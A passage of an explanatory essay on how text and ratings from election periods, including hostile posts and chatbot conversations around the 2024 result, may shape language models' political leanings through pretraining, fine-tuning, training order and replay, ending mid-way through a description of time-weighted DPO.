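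The classifier may also explain some of the stability. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) found that politicians had become less civil over time, especially in the most hostile range. The upward trend did not appear when the researchers repeated the analysis with Perspective scores, which they linked to the tool's known problems comparing periods and languages. Avalle and colleagues checked their findings about conversations with other classifiers and got similar results, but agreement among today's classifiers isn't strong evidence that any of them recognises insults from 1993.

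### A few very active users

People differ greatly in how much they post, so the average comment can be much angrier than the average person. Suppose a forum has 1,000 users. In a quiet week, 980 of them write one comment each, and 2% of those comments are abusive. The other 20 write 50 comments each, and 30% of theirs are abusive. About 320 of the 1,980 comments, or 16%, are then abusive, but the average of the users' individual rates of abuse is under 3%.

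Now suppose an election campaign begins and the 20 heavy posters write twice as much, while everyone else posts as before. The abusive share of comments rises from 16% to 21%, even though each person is abusive in the same share of their comments as before. This is the composition effect, a change in the text caused by a shift in who writes it and how much they write.

Real platforms resemble the example in some ways. Avalle and colleagues found that a few users wrote far more than the rest on all eight platforms. Extremely toxic users were rare, between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. In the 2022 Reddit study, the number of active abusive accounts grew along with the number of toxic comments. *Online Political Discourse in the Trump Era* links the 2016 increase in Republican forums partly to fringe groups entering the mainstream, so the increase could reflect new arrivals as well as angrier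 regulars.

However, Avalle and colleagues also found that most active users had written at least one toxic comment, so a developer who removed the worst accounts would still leave a good deal of hostile text. *From toxicity to conformity*, a study of Telegram, found that users were more toxic in chats where the other members were more toxic. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) argues that researchers miss a lot when they treat toxicity as a single phenomenon, because it varies between political issues and ideological groups. A collection of election posts from one forum may therefore be a poor guide to the public's mood, and even to how the same people write elsewhere.

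### What people type to an assistant

People usually write to an assistant without an audience and because they want something done. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examines what they ask for in 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. The largest, WildChat, has 3.18 million conversations from users of free chatbot services who agreed to have their messages released. LMSYS-Chat adds 991,000 from a site where people compare models. ShareChat has the remaining 129,000, which users of ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants chose to share through public links.

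Zu counted a message as political if it dealt with public power or the business of government. This included messages about elections and parties, questions about welfare benefits, and requests to draft a complaint to a public agency. After a first screen removed clearly irrelevant messages, two language models, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled the rest using the same written instructions. For each political message, they recorded the topic, what the user wanted, and whether the user expressed a position. If so, they placed the position on economic and social scales from −2 (left) to +2 (right) and rated its emotional intensity from 0 (calm) to 3 (hostile). The main results use GPT-4.1-mini's labels, and Claude Haiku 4.5's labels serve as a check.

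To test the labels, Zu compared them with human coding of 3,000 messages. The two agreed on whether a message was political 85% of the time. The model found 92% of the messages that the human coding counted as political, but 23% of those it labelled political were false alarms, so it probably overestimates political use. Agreement was lower on topic (61%) and purpose (64%). The labels are good enough for comparing large groups of messages, but any single label could easily be wrong.

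Political content appeared in 3.9% of all conversations. The share was 3.3% in WildChat, 3.9% in LMSYS-Chat and 18.7% in ShareChat, which consists of conversations people chose to share. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) provides a rough check. It used a different classifier on a smaller set of 42,300 WildChat conversations from the United States and classed 3.5% as political, somewhat above Zu's 2.3% for WildChat users in North America. By either estimate, politics is a small part of what people discuss with assistants. Only 4.8% of WildChat's political conversations were about elections and voting, which is about one in 630 of all its conversations.

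Most political messages were practical requests. Of the 248,935 messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% for help with writing, and 11.8% for work on a document, such as a summary or translation. Only 9.4% gave an opinion or made an argument. In WildChat, users took an explicit position in 8.2% of political conversations, compared with 27.8% in ShareChat. Across all three collections, Zu found 19,427 conversations in which a user took a political stance, fewer than one in 200.

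### Before and after the call

The Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the presidential election on 6 November 2024. Zu compared WildChat conversations from just before and just after the announcement. Election day would have been a worse dividing line, because people knew the date in advance and interest had been building for months.

The method, called regression discontinuity in time, fits one trend line to the conversations before the call and another to those after it, and measures the gap between the lines at the moment of the call:

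Y = α + τD + β₁r + β₂Dr + ε

Y is the outcome for one conversation, such as whether the user took a position, and r is the time since the call, negative for earlier conversations. D is 0 before the call and 1 after it. The β terms let the trend's slope differ before and after the call, α is the level just before the call, and ε is whatever the lines don't explain. τ is the size of the jump, which is the quantity of interest. Conversations closest to the call get the most weight, and the main estimates for American users use six to ten days on either side. The table gives Zu's estimates of τ for users in the United States and elsewhere.

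| Outcome | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Political share of all conversations | +3.9 points | +1.0 point |
| Political conversations in which the user takes a position | +8.5 points | +1.6 points (not significant) |
| Political conversations with emotionally charged language | +6.4 points | −0.4 points (not significant) |
| Emotional intensity where the user takes a position (0 to 3) | +0.55 | −0.01 (not significant) |
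| Ideological extremity where the user takes a position (distance from the centre of the scales) | +0.21 | −0.03 (not significant) |

People everywhere talked to the chatbot about politics more, but only Americans clearly changed how they wrote about it. Users abroad had the same services and news, so a technical change or a worldwide burst of attention can't easily explain the difference.

Position-taking also rose by 8.5 points in American political conversations about subjects other than the election, such as immigration or welfare. A developer who removed every message about the election would therefore keep much of the change in how people wrote.

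The increase in position-taking stayed between 7.7 and 8.2 points when Zu varied the window from 7 to 42 days. It remained positive when Zu moved the dividing line six hours earlier but shrank sharply when the line was six hours later, probably because users were already reacting to the returns on election night. Other estimates are less reliable. The size of the rise in political conversations depends on how one defines politics, and an apparent shift to the right on economic questions was unstable.

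Zu and Holliday and colleagues seem to disagree about the same election. Zu found that American users wrote with more hostility after the race was called, while Holliday and colleagues' surveys found no increase in dislike of the other party. The simplest explanation is that the election changed what people chose to say more than what they felt. The composition effect could also explain part of Zu's result. He compared conversations rather than following the same people, so more opinionated users may have opened the chatbot that week. He found no jump in the number of conversations or in their length and language, which makes a large change in the user base less likely. But a few hundred newcomers could still matter, because the estimates for intensity and extremity each come from only about 540 American conversations.

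The sample also limits how widely the results apply. WildChat's users used a free public service and agreed to have their messages released, so they may differ from people who pay for an assistant or use one at work. The before-and-after comparison covers only one election, which had a quick and undisputed result. A count that took weeks might produce a smaller jump, or several.

### Messages and ratings from an event window

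Developers often train later models on conversations with earlier ones, so Zu's figures are relevant to the data they collect. Based on Zu's averages, about 230 of every 10,000 conversations with American users in an ordinary week would be political, and the user would take a position in about 19 of those. Adding the jumps at the call raises these counts to about 620 and 104. These estimates are rough because they mix an average for North America with one for all of WildChat, and the higher counts describe the moment of the call, not the whole week. But they suggest that the share of conversations in which the user takes a political position could grow about fivefold and still be only about 1%.

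Practical political requests would also increase, from about 211 to 516. A developer who discarded the whole event window to remove a much smaller number of angry messages would lose these requests, which show what voters need from an assistant when a result comes in. Zu advises researchers who build training or evaluation data from such conversations to separate requests for help from expressions of opinion, and to group the data by event window. Developers could then give less weight to the opinions and keep the requests. Training experiments would be needed to find out how much a model absorbs from the angry messages if they stay in.

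Ratings need more care than messages, because a rating is a judgment even when the request was purely practical. Neither Zu nor the surveys covered ratings, but the survey results suggest where they would be least reliable. Most Americans' feelings about the parties hardly moved in November 2024, so ratings of an assistant's tone, or of its summary of a tax plan, might be much the same in any month. Ratings of an answer about whether the election was fair could change much more. The share of Republicans who trusted the outcome rose by almost 50 points within days, and the main thing they had learned in between was that their candidate had won. If a developer had asked the same Republican raters to judge the same answer a week before the election and a week after, many might have reversed their judgment.

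## What models take from political text in training

Angry posts and reversed ratings matter to a developer only if a model learns something from them. The most relevant experiment is now old. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave two small language models extra training on text from one political side or the other and measured whether the models' political answers changed.

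### Partisan text before and after 2017

Feng and colleagues further trained two language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text of similar size. RoBERTa fills in missing words, while GPT-2, a predecessor of today's chatbots, continues a passage. Three of the collections held news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The other three each held roughly 800,000 to 950,000 Reddit posts, from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums respectively.

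They scored the results with the political compass test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed". A person marks each statement from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and the site turns the answers into an economic score (left to right) and a social score (liberal to conservative), each from −10 to 10. To test RoBERTa, the researchers gave it a sentence with a gap where "agree" or "disagree" would go, then added up the probabilities it assigned to agreeing words and to disagreeing words. If the agreeing total was higher by more than 0.3, they counted the answer as strong agreement. GPT-2 wrote a short reply to each statement, and another model judged whether the reply agreed.

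The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Most of the shifts were small, but RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. On average, Reddit moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. The gap was narrower on the economic score, which Reddit moved by 0.90 and news by 0.61. Feng and colleagues suggest that people on social media argue more about social issues and "culture wars", while news outlets spend more time on the economy. Style may also have contributed to Reddit's larger effect, since Reddit users often write in the first person, as the test sentence does.

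To test whether a changing political climate would affect the models, Feng and colleagues split each collection at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump first took office, and trained separate models on the earlier and later text. In most set-ups, the model trained on the later text was further from the centre. One exception was RoBERTa trained on right-leaning Reddit posts, where the later version was further to the economic left than the earlier one. GPT-2 showed a similar shift when trained on right-leaning news. The researchers speculate that the models had picked up anti-establishment feeling about the economy among right-wing writers.

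The researchers used a classifier to remove hateful posts before training because they wanted to know what ordinary political text would do. The model therefore picked up the polarisation from mostly civil writing. A developer who screens abuse out of election-week text should expect the remaining text to lean politically as well.

The dates are a bigger problem for studying elections. The split divides the text into two political eras, and the whole 2016 campaign, including election night, falls in the earlier one. The later era mixes campaigns with long periods of ordinary politics, so the comparison doesn't separate campaign weeks from quiet ones. The later collections were also larger. Left-leaning Reddit, for example, had 237,525 posts before the split and 558,125 after it. Size probably doesn't explain the whole shift, because RoBERTa's scores stayed well short of the extremes even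 when Feng and colleagues gave it more partisan text and trained it for longer.

Scores on the Political Compass Test can also move for reasons that have nothing to do with politics. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained four newer models on pairs of datasets, one political and one neutral, for four kinds of task. Neutral text significantly shifted the social score in fifteen of the sixteen combinations of model and task, and political text did so in thirteen. Each kind of text significantly shifted the economic score in eleven.

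This weakens the 2017 comparison more than the left–right one. Extra training of any sort can apparently shift a model's score, and some of those shifts will be away from the center. That less easily explains why scores would so often move left after training on left-leaning text and right after training on right-leaning text.

Feng and colleagues also found effects that don't depend on the questionnaire. They trained versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation and tested them on statements that fact-checkers had already rated. The versions previously trained on right-leaning text accepted a false claim about record crime from Trump's 2016 campaign, which the left-trained versions rejected. The reverse happened with a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, Michigan. These are two chosen examples, but in the broader results, too, models detected more misinformation from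 the other side's media. Partisan text had affected the models' judgement of facts as well as their opinions, even though all the detectors later received the same fact-checking training.

### How much political text models read

Feng and colleagues chose the text used to train their models. Ordinary pretraining collections are too large for anyone to choose passage by passage, and until recently nobody had measured how much of them is political. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined about 1.4 million English documents from the public training data of three open models, excluding code and mathematics collections. They used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

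On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.46% of the post-training documents were politically engaged, meaning that they leaned left or right. There were about three left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one on average, but the imbalance was greater in post-training. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 in the four pretraining collections, compared with 4.5 in the preference data for the model OLMo 3 and 6.3 in the worked examples that taught it to respond as an assistant. The models that labelled the documents tended to miss left-leaning ones more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

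Ceron and colleagues then compared the opinions in the data with the opinions of the models. For eight policy positions, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration, they scored the documents as follows:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

S is the number of documents that support the position and O is the number that oppose it. If 75 documents support a larger welfare state and 25 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. The researchers scored the models on 239 statements from European websites that help voters compare parties. They put each statement to a model in 72 wordings, 30 times per wording, and recorded how consistently it agreed or disagreed.

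The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. OLMo 3 already matched its data closely before post-training, with a correlation of about 0.91 that rose only slightly afterwards. The weakest correlation was 0.66, for Pythia, an older model that gave many unusable answers, and it was not statistically significant.

Ceron and colleagues stress that a correlation doesn't establish cause. This caution is especially important here because the pretraining collections had nearly identical stances, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, so a model would match another developer's data about as well as its own. The finding is consistent with models absorbing opinions from their training text, but only an experiment can show that different text would have produced different opinions.

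### The same events in different words

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, continued the pretraining of separate copies of Llama 2 13b, an open model that had seen little Chinese. Each copy was trained on one of three collections of Chinese text: newspaper articles scripted by the government, unscripted articles from state-controlled media that matched the scripted ones by topic and date, or a random sample of web pages. Every copy then received the same standard post-training in English.

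The researchers asked each version of the model 144 questions about China's leaders and political system. When asked in Chinese, the version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. The other two collections also made answers more favourable, but by less.

This experiment is useful for thinking about elections because the matched articles covered similar events to the scripted ones, on similar dates. The extra effect of the scripted articles therefore came from something other than the news itself, most likely the way they described it. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After the most training on matched articles, the model answered no and described a hybrid system. After the same amount of training on scripted articles, it called China a democratic country. Post-training did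 not remove the difference, though it wasn't designed to.

An American campaign would probably have a weaker effect per article. Waight and colleagues expect this kind of influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data. Campaigns produce a lot of text and repeat themselves, but English is the most common language in most models' training data.

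Text from around one election is a small part of a model's pretraining data. Suppose the data covers ten years, and people wrote three times as much about politics as usual in the four weeks around the election. Those weeks would supply about 2.3% of the political documents. If 5.4% of all documents are political, that is roughly one document in 800. A developer who later fine-tunes the model on recent conversations could give election text a much larger share.

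### Fine-tuning on one side's text

Researchers have repeatedly shown that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, can push a model to the political left or right. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes PoliTune, a 2024 project that made left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the same models. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of post-training that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports similar fine-tuning towards American liberal and conservative views, using worked examples instead of preference pairs.

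How far such models shift politically depends on the measure. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) tested two of them, Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT, alongside ordinary assistants of the time. He compared their wording with speeches in Congress, rated the leaning of their policy proposals, measured how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures, and gave them three political questionnaires. On a score combining these measures, both were more slanted than any other model he tested. Yet Rightwing GPT used phrases favoured by Republican legislators only slightly more than phrases favoured by Democrats.

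*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model's stance on one political topic also changed its stance on unrelated ones. The researchers traced this partly to "general political neurons", units inside the model that respond to political training whatever the topic. Their mitigation method reduced the spillover by 20% on average. Training on one-sided conversations about a disputed vote count could therefore affect a model's answers about taxes or immigration.

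These experiments used text that researchers had picked to favour one side, whereas an election produces text from all sides. The effects of left-leaning and right-leaning posts might largely cancel out on a left–right scale, but not on a point where both sides agree. If Democrats and Republicans each write that the other party cheats whenever it can, a model could learn to predict that both parties will cheat while its measured slant stays at zero. None of the studies above would have detected that, because they measured positions on a political spectrum or opinions about particular policies and governments.

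Normal post-training also affects what survives from earlier stages, but researchers disagree about how. Rozado found that base models, which have had only pretraining, leaned slightly left and finished assistants leaned left more clearly. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences and found that post-training made the model more balanced. Given "Medicare for All would", the base model predicted disaster for the American people, while the finished one described the proposal neutrally.

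Differences in what the researchers asked for help reconcile the two results. Rozado requested policy recommendations, which force a model to take a position, while Tam's sentences left room to list several views. Tam argues that some earlier findings of a left lean came from tests that forced a choice. The post-training data that Ceron and colleagues examined would fit either result, since they contained little political content, but that content leaned heavily left.

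Tam also examined the model's internal activity, using patterns that distinguish Democratic from Republican tweets by members of Congress. The finished version still contained a structured difference between the parties, but that difference no longer drove its output. She concludes that post-training had disconnected the model's partisan information from its output without erasing it, and that signals about a user's own politics might reconnect the two. She studied one small model from 2024 and built her main measure from the finished version, so the measure describes the base version less reliably. If the pattern holds more widely, an assistant that sounds neutral may still retain what it learned from a bitter campaign.

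Even post-training with no political aim can introduce a lean. Developers often use a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that reward models trained to score true statements above false ones also scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones, even after the researchers excluded explicitly political content. They suspected that the false and right-leaning statements might share a stylistic feature, such as more negative words. If so, a simple word-counting model should have shown the same bias, but in most of the datasets it didn't.

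### Leaving hostile text out, or putting it in

Deleting hostile text before pretraining is the obvious precaution against a hostile campaign, but it can make models worse at recognising toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found this effect in models trained on filtered text, although they also wrote fewer toxic passages. An assistant needs to recognise toxicity to summarise an angry thread or help an election office identify threats.

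In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to training data on purpose. They trained small models from scratch on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share rose from zero to 25% in five-point steps. The posts came from the site's "politically incorrect" board, so much of this material was political.

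The researchers then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was in one of two tests, on a scale from 0 to 100, for models trained on clean text and on the 10% mixture. Steering pushes a model away from a concept by adjusting its internal activity while it writes.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
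| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it, but after every treatment it was less toxic. Steering helped most when 4chan made up around 10% of the training text, and helped less when the share was too high. Strong steering also made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan.

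Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has room to keep apart, so the rare ones overlap with others. If a model has seen little abuse, its representation of abuse overlaps with unrelated concepts, and suppressing it damages those too. More examples make the concept more distinct and easier to suppress. The researchers saw this separation in a tiny artificial network. In larger models, they found that a simple classifier could detect toxicity from internal activity slightly more accurately after the models were trained on 4chan text.

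Developers could also keep the hostile text and label it. Li and colleagues tested an earlier method that puts a toxic or non-toxic label before each training passage and later prompts the model with the non-toxic label. On clean web pages this roughly halved toxicity in the test shown above, to 19.0, but it hardly helped in their other test. Such labels are one practical way to teach a model about a judgement without teaching it to share that judgement, so the mixed result is a little discouraging.

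These results concern tone, because the toxicity scores came from Perspective, the classifier used in the study of eight platforms. The scores are weak evidence of whether a political idea is acceptable. A polite essay proposing to strike the losing party's supporters off the electoral roll could score as non-toxic. Li and colleagues didn't measure political opinions, and they leave open whether their finding extends to other traits that developers want to control. Given this work, a developer could reasonably keep some hostile election text, provided that post-training then deals with the tone. It is unknown whether this would also make the model easier to steer away from the norms in that text.

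### An experiment nobody has published

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to isolate text from an election period and test its effect on a current assistant. Some work comes close. *Agent-Based Simulations of Online Political Discussions* (2025), a case study on German elections, fine-tuned a small Llama model on political tweets and replies. The researchers wanted to imitate the people who wrote them, so they had no reason to ask how an assistant would change. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of models trained only on text written up to a set date, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. A researcher could compare the versions from before and after an election, but any differences could also come from text about other events that year.

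With a few changes, the design used by Waight and colleagues could fill the gap. OLMo 3 would be suitable because its training data are public and predate the November 2026 midterms. Researchers would continue pretraining a separate copy of the model on each of five text collections with the same number of words, then give every copy the same post-training.

| Version | Extra training text | Reason for including it |
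|---|---|---|
| Event | Posts and articles from the two weeks on either side of 3 November 2026 | Contains the election window |
| Quiet | Text by the same writers, on the same subjects, from an ordinary month of 2025 | Separates campaign weeks from political text in general |
| Civil event | The event text without its toxic passages | Shows whether hostility carries the effect |
| Labelled event | The event text with each opinion marked as its writer's view | Tests whether labels stop a model from adopting verdicts |
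| Unrelated | Recipes, manuals and mathematics | Catches changes that any extra training would cause |

Using the same writers in the event and quiet versions guards against the composition effect. Each version would also need several training runs, since the results of a single run can be partly due to chance.

The tests should measure facts, norms and tone separately. Questions about who won and when each state certified its result would show what the model had learned about the event. To test norms, researchers could describe a candidate who trails by 2,000 votes with every ballot counted, ask whether she should concede, and then swap the parties. They could ask the same question about a candidate in an invented country to see whether the model had learned a general rule or only an opinion about 2026. To test tone, they could give the model everyday requests, such as summarizing a tax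 plan, and score the hostility of its answers.

Testing before and after post-training would show how much of an effect survives:

carry-over = (event − quiet, after post-training) / (event − quiet, before post-training)

Suppose that before post-training, 30% of the event version's answers describe a close count as suspicious, compared with 20% of the quiet version's. If post-training lowers those figures to 12% and 10%, the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2, a carry-over of 0.2. A carry-over near 1 would mean that post-training had left most of the difference in place, and developers would have to deal with the problem in the training data.

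Small models take little enough computing time to make the experiment practical. Li and colleagues trained each of their models from scratch in under twelve hours on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. Fifteen runs of that size, three for each version, would take about a week on the same machines. Adding the extra text at the end of pretraining is a weakness, because the text may have more influence there than if it were spread throughout, so a careful study would try both placements.

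The effect of ratings on models needs a separate experiment. Researchers could ask a panel of Democrats and Republicans to compare the same pairs of answers in October and again in mid-November, then use DPO to train two copies of one model, one on each month's choices. If the 2024 surveys are a guide, the copies would differ mainly on whether the votes were counted fairly, and the November copy would learn from both the winning side's increased trust in the count and the losing side's new doubts about it.

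## How the date and order of training data affect what a model learns

When developers update a model with recent conversations or ratings after an election, that material comes at the end of training, where the recency effect may give it extra influence. To judge how much this matters, we need to separate three properties of training data that people often confuse: when someone wrote a text, where it falls in the training order, and how much text comes from each period.

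### Date, order and volume

A concession speech from 2016 has a fixed date, but if the developer shuffles the training collection, the model may process the speech in the first hour of training or the last. The collection may contain one copy, or thousands because news sites reprinted it. An experiment that changes two of these properties at once can't show which one made the difference. The comparison of text from before and after January 2017 has this problem, because the later collections were also larger.

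Even the date of a text can be hard to establish. Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web and labels each page with the month it was copied. A page from 2016 can therefore appear again in a 2024 copy. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained models on these copies one month at a time. The models often predicted a given month's Wikipedia text best after training on copies made years later, probably because those copies contained the same facts. A developer who gives less weight to the November 2024 copy would therefore leave much of that month's text at full weight in later copies.

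*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the number of times a fact appeared in the training text strongly predicted whether a model could recall it. However, *LMEnt* (2025) followed a one-billion-parameter model through pretraining and found that it forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

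When a claim and its contradiction are equally common, models tend to prefer the correct one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this mainly by giving models each problem twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. The models showed no preference for the right answers when the wrong ones all followed one coherent rule. Inconsistent election rumours may therefore mislead a model less than a single false story that everyone tells the same way.

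### Traces of training order

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, tested whether training order alone leaves a detectable trace in a model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. Each of the 16,000 people appeared in only one set, under a random string of letters instead of a name, so the model couldn't use facts from its earlier training. A typical question was when one of these people was born, with an answer such as "1st century BC". The dates in the facts were unrelated to the training order, and the sets were otherwise alike.

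The researchers then asked the model new questions about the invented names, recorded its internal activity, and averaged the recordings for each set. In a suitable two-dimensional view, the six averages lay on a straight line in the order of training. A simple classifier trained on this activity could tell names in the first set from names in the sixth with more than 90% accuracy, even for names it had not been trained on. Neighbouring sets were harder to tell apart. In a two-set version, the researchers trained the model to report which set a name came from, and it was right about 80% of the time.

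The researchers then trained the model again on one of the earlier sets. That set's average moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so the trace mainly reflects when the model last trained on something rather than when it first did. The amount of training also affected the trace. When they trained the model on one set fifteen times instead of five, that set's average moved further towards the recent end.

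The trace was hard to remove. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the classifier still distinguished the first set from the sixth with about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the researchers mixed the sets from the start, no trace appeared. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary pretraining, in which developers usually train on text from many years together.

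This experiment provides very little evidence about how models learn values. None of the facts contradicted each other, so it didn't test whether a model favours newer claims over older ones, and none of them expressed a judgement. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that the model uses the trace when it answers ordinary questions. A model could contain a trace of having trained on election-week posts last and still give them no extra weight when a user asks whether a candidate should concede.

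### Whether the latest political training wins

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues tested how the order of training data affects a model's opinions. They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats gave one answer and most Republicans another. They built eleven training sets, with the share of Democratic answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on one set and then another.

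The result depended on the training method. When both rounds used worked examples, the second round largely determined the model's opinions. Even models that gave almost only Republican or almost only Democratic answers after the first round returned to an even split after a second set with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. Models trained with DPO kept much more of their earlier opinions. A balanced second set changed them little, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to reach an even split.

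In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) also found that worked examples set a model's positions quickly. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was near its peak within the first 9% of training. Preference training afterwards usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets expressed similar values. It did shift the model's positions when the researchers built pairs that differed sharply in values. Ratings from an election week could include such pairs, for example one answer that urges the loser to concede and another that defends holding out.

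Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made models more neutral because its replies came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. This kind of fine-tuning trains a model to produce the reply to a user's message, so the angrier messages that Americans sent after the 2024 result would probably affect the model less than the assistant's replies to them. This no longer applies if a developer puts whole conversations into pretraining, because the model then learns to predict the user's words as well.

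An opinion that later training has replaced may still be easy to bring back. Liu and colleagues took models that had favoured Democratic answers throughout and models that had started Republican and ended Democratic, then fine-tuned both groups on Republican answers. In three-stage training sequences, this reversed 28% of the Democratic answers in the first group and 83% in the second. A test given just after a corrective update could miss this difference, because both groups would give mostly Democratic answers.

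Models also generally exaggerated the majority in their training set. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model would usually side with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions the training covered. Having the model reason before it answered reduced this exaggeration. Diluting the opinions with unrelated material did not eliminate it.

### Replay and forgetting

Training on new material can also make a model worse at what it learned earlier, which researchers call forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, mixing older data into later training. TiC-LM tested replay on web text from 114 months between May 2013 and July 2024. The researchers trained a model on the first month, then updated it on each later month in turn. Some versions trained only on the new month. In others, the new month made up half of each update, and the rest was divided among all the earlier months.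 In a third group, every month so far had an equal share, so the newest month supplied less than 1% of the final update.

The table shows how much worse each kind of model predicted text from earlier months than a model trained on all the months together. Zero means equally good, and a negative score means better.

| Test material | New month only | Half replay | Equal share for every month |
|---|---|---|---|
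| General web text | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| News sites | 0.071 | 0.005 | −0.009 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.048 | 0.000 | −0.025 |
| Programming questions (Stack Overflow) | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| Manuals for PyTorch, a programming library | −0.020 | 0.020 | 0.106 |

Replay removed most of the forgetting on general web text. On news sites, half replay did the same without making the model worse at predicting the current month. But replay made models worse on Stack Overflow and PyTorch, where the material changes quickly. PyTorch came out in 2016, so replay kept training models on text from before it existed. Replay did help with the manuals for NumPy, a programming library that dates from 1995. On general web text, equal shares also left models clearly worse at predicting the newest month.

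Old text about how recounts work, or about why losing candidates have conceded, probably stays useful as old mathematics does, while text about who holds an office goes out of date like a manual. This comparison is an inference, because the researchers measured how well models predicted text and didn't test them on political questions.

Work from 2026 has made replay more selective. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly checked which older examples a model had become worse at predicting, and replayed those. When trained on legal text, their model forgot 43% less than one with a fixed 10% of replay and learned the new material equally well. *When to Review* (2026) uses spaced repetition, the flash-card technique, because replaying everything equally wastes effort on examples the model still remembers.

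Developers may not need to store the old data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had models generate their own replay text before learning something new, which almost eliminated forgetting. It worked less well for small models that had little capacity left after training on a large amount of text. But a method like this preserves whatever the model has learned, good or bad. If a model learned during one campaign to describe every close count as suspicious, replaying its own text would help keep that habit through the next campaign.

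The form of new training material also affects how much older knowledge a model keeps. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact and then ten more. The model then answered questions about the first fact correctly 8% to 9% of the time when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% of the time when they came as varied examples. Campaign text is very repetitive, so it may displace more older knowledge than its volume would suggest, although nobody seems to have tested this.

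Replay also can't fully make up for the original order of the training data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that including specialist text early in pretraining had benefits that remained whatever replay the researchers used later. A developer who wants a model to learn electoral procedure well may therefore do better to include text about it from the start than to add it before each election.

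### Giving newer preferences more weight

Replay counteracts the influence of recent data. Some methods for learning from ratings deliberately increase that influence, because people's preferences change and old ratings can go out of date. The clearest example is Non-Stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which dates from 2024. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes its revised form.

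Ordinary DPO learns from comparisons in which someone preferred answer a to answer b for a question x. The loss for each comparison, which training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −log σ(h)

h = τ × log( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) − τ × log( π(b|x) / π₀(b|x) )

Here π(a|x) is the probability the model now gives to answer a, and π₀(a|x) is the probability given by a fixed copy of the model from before this training. τ sets how strongly changes from that copy count, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start the two versions are identical, so h is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, so that h reaches 2, the loss falls to 0.13. Every comparison counts equally, regardless of when it was made.

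NS-DPO multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight that depends on its age:

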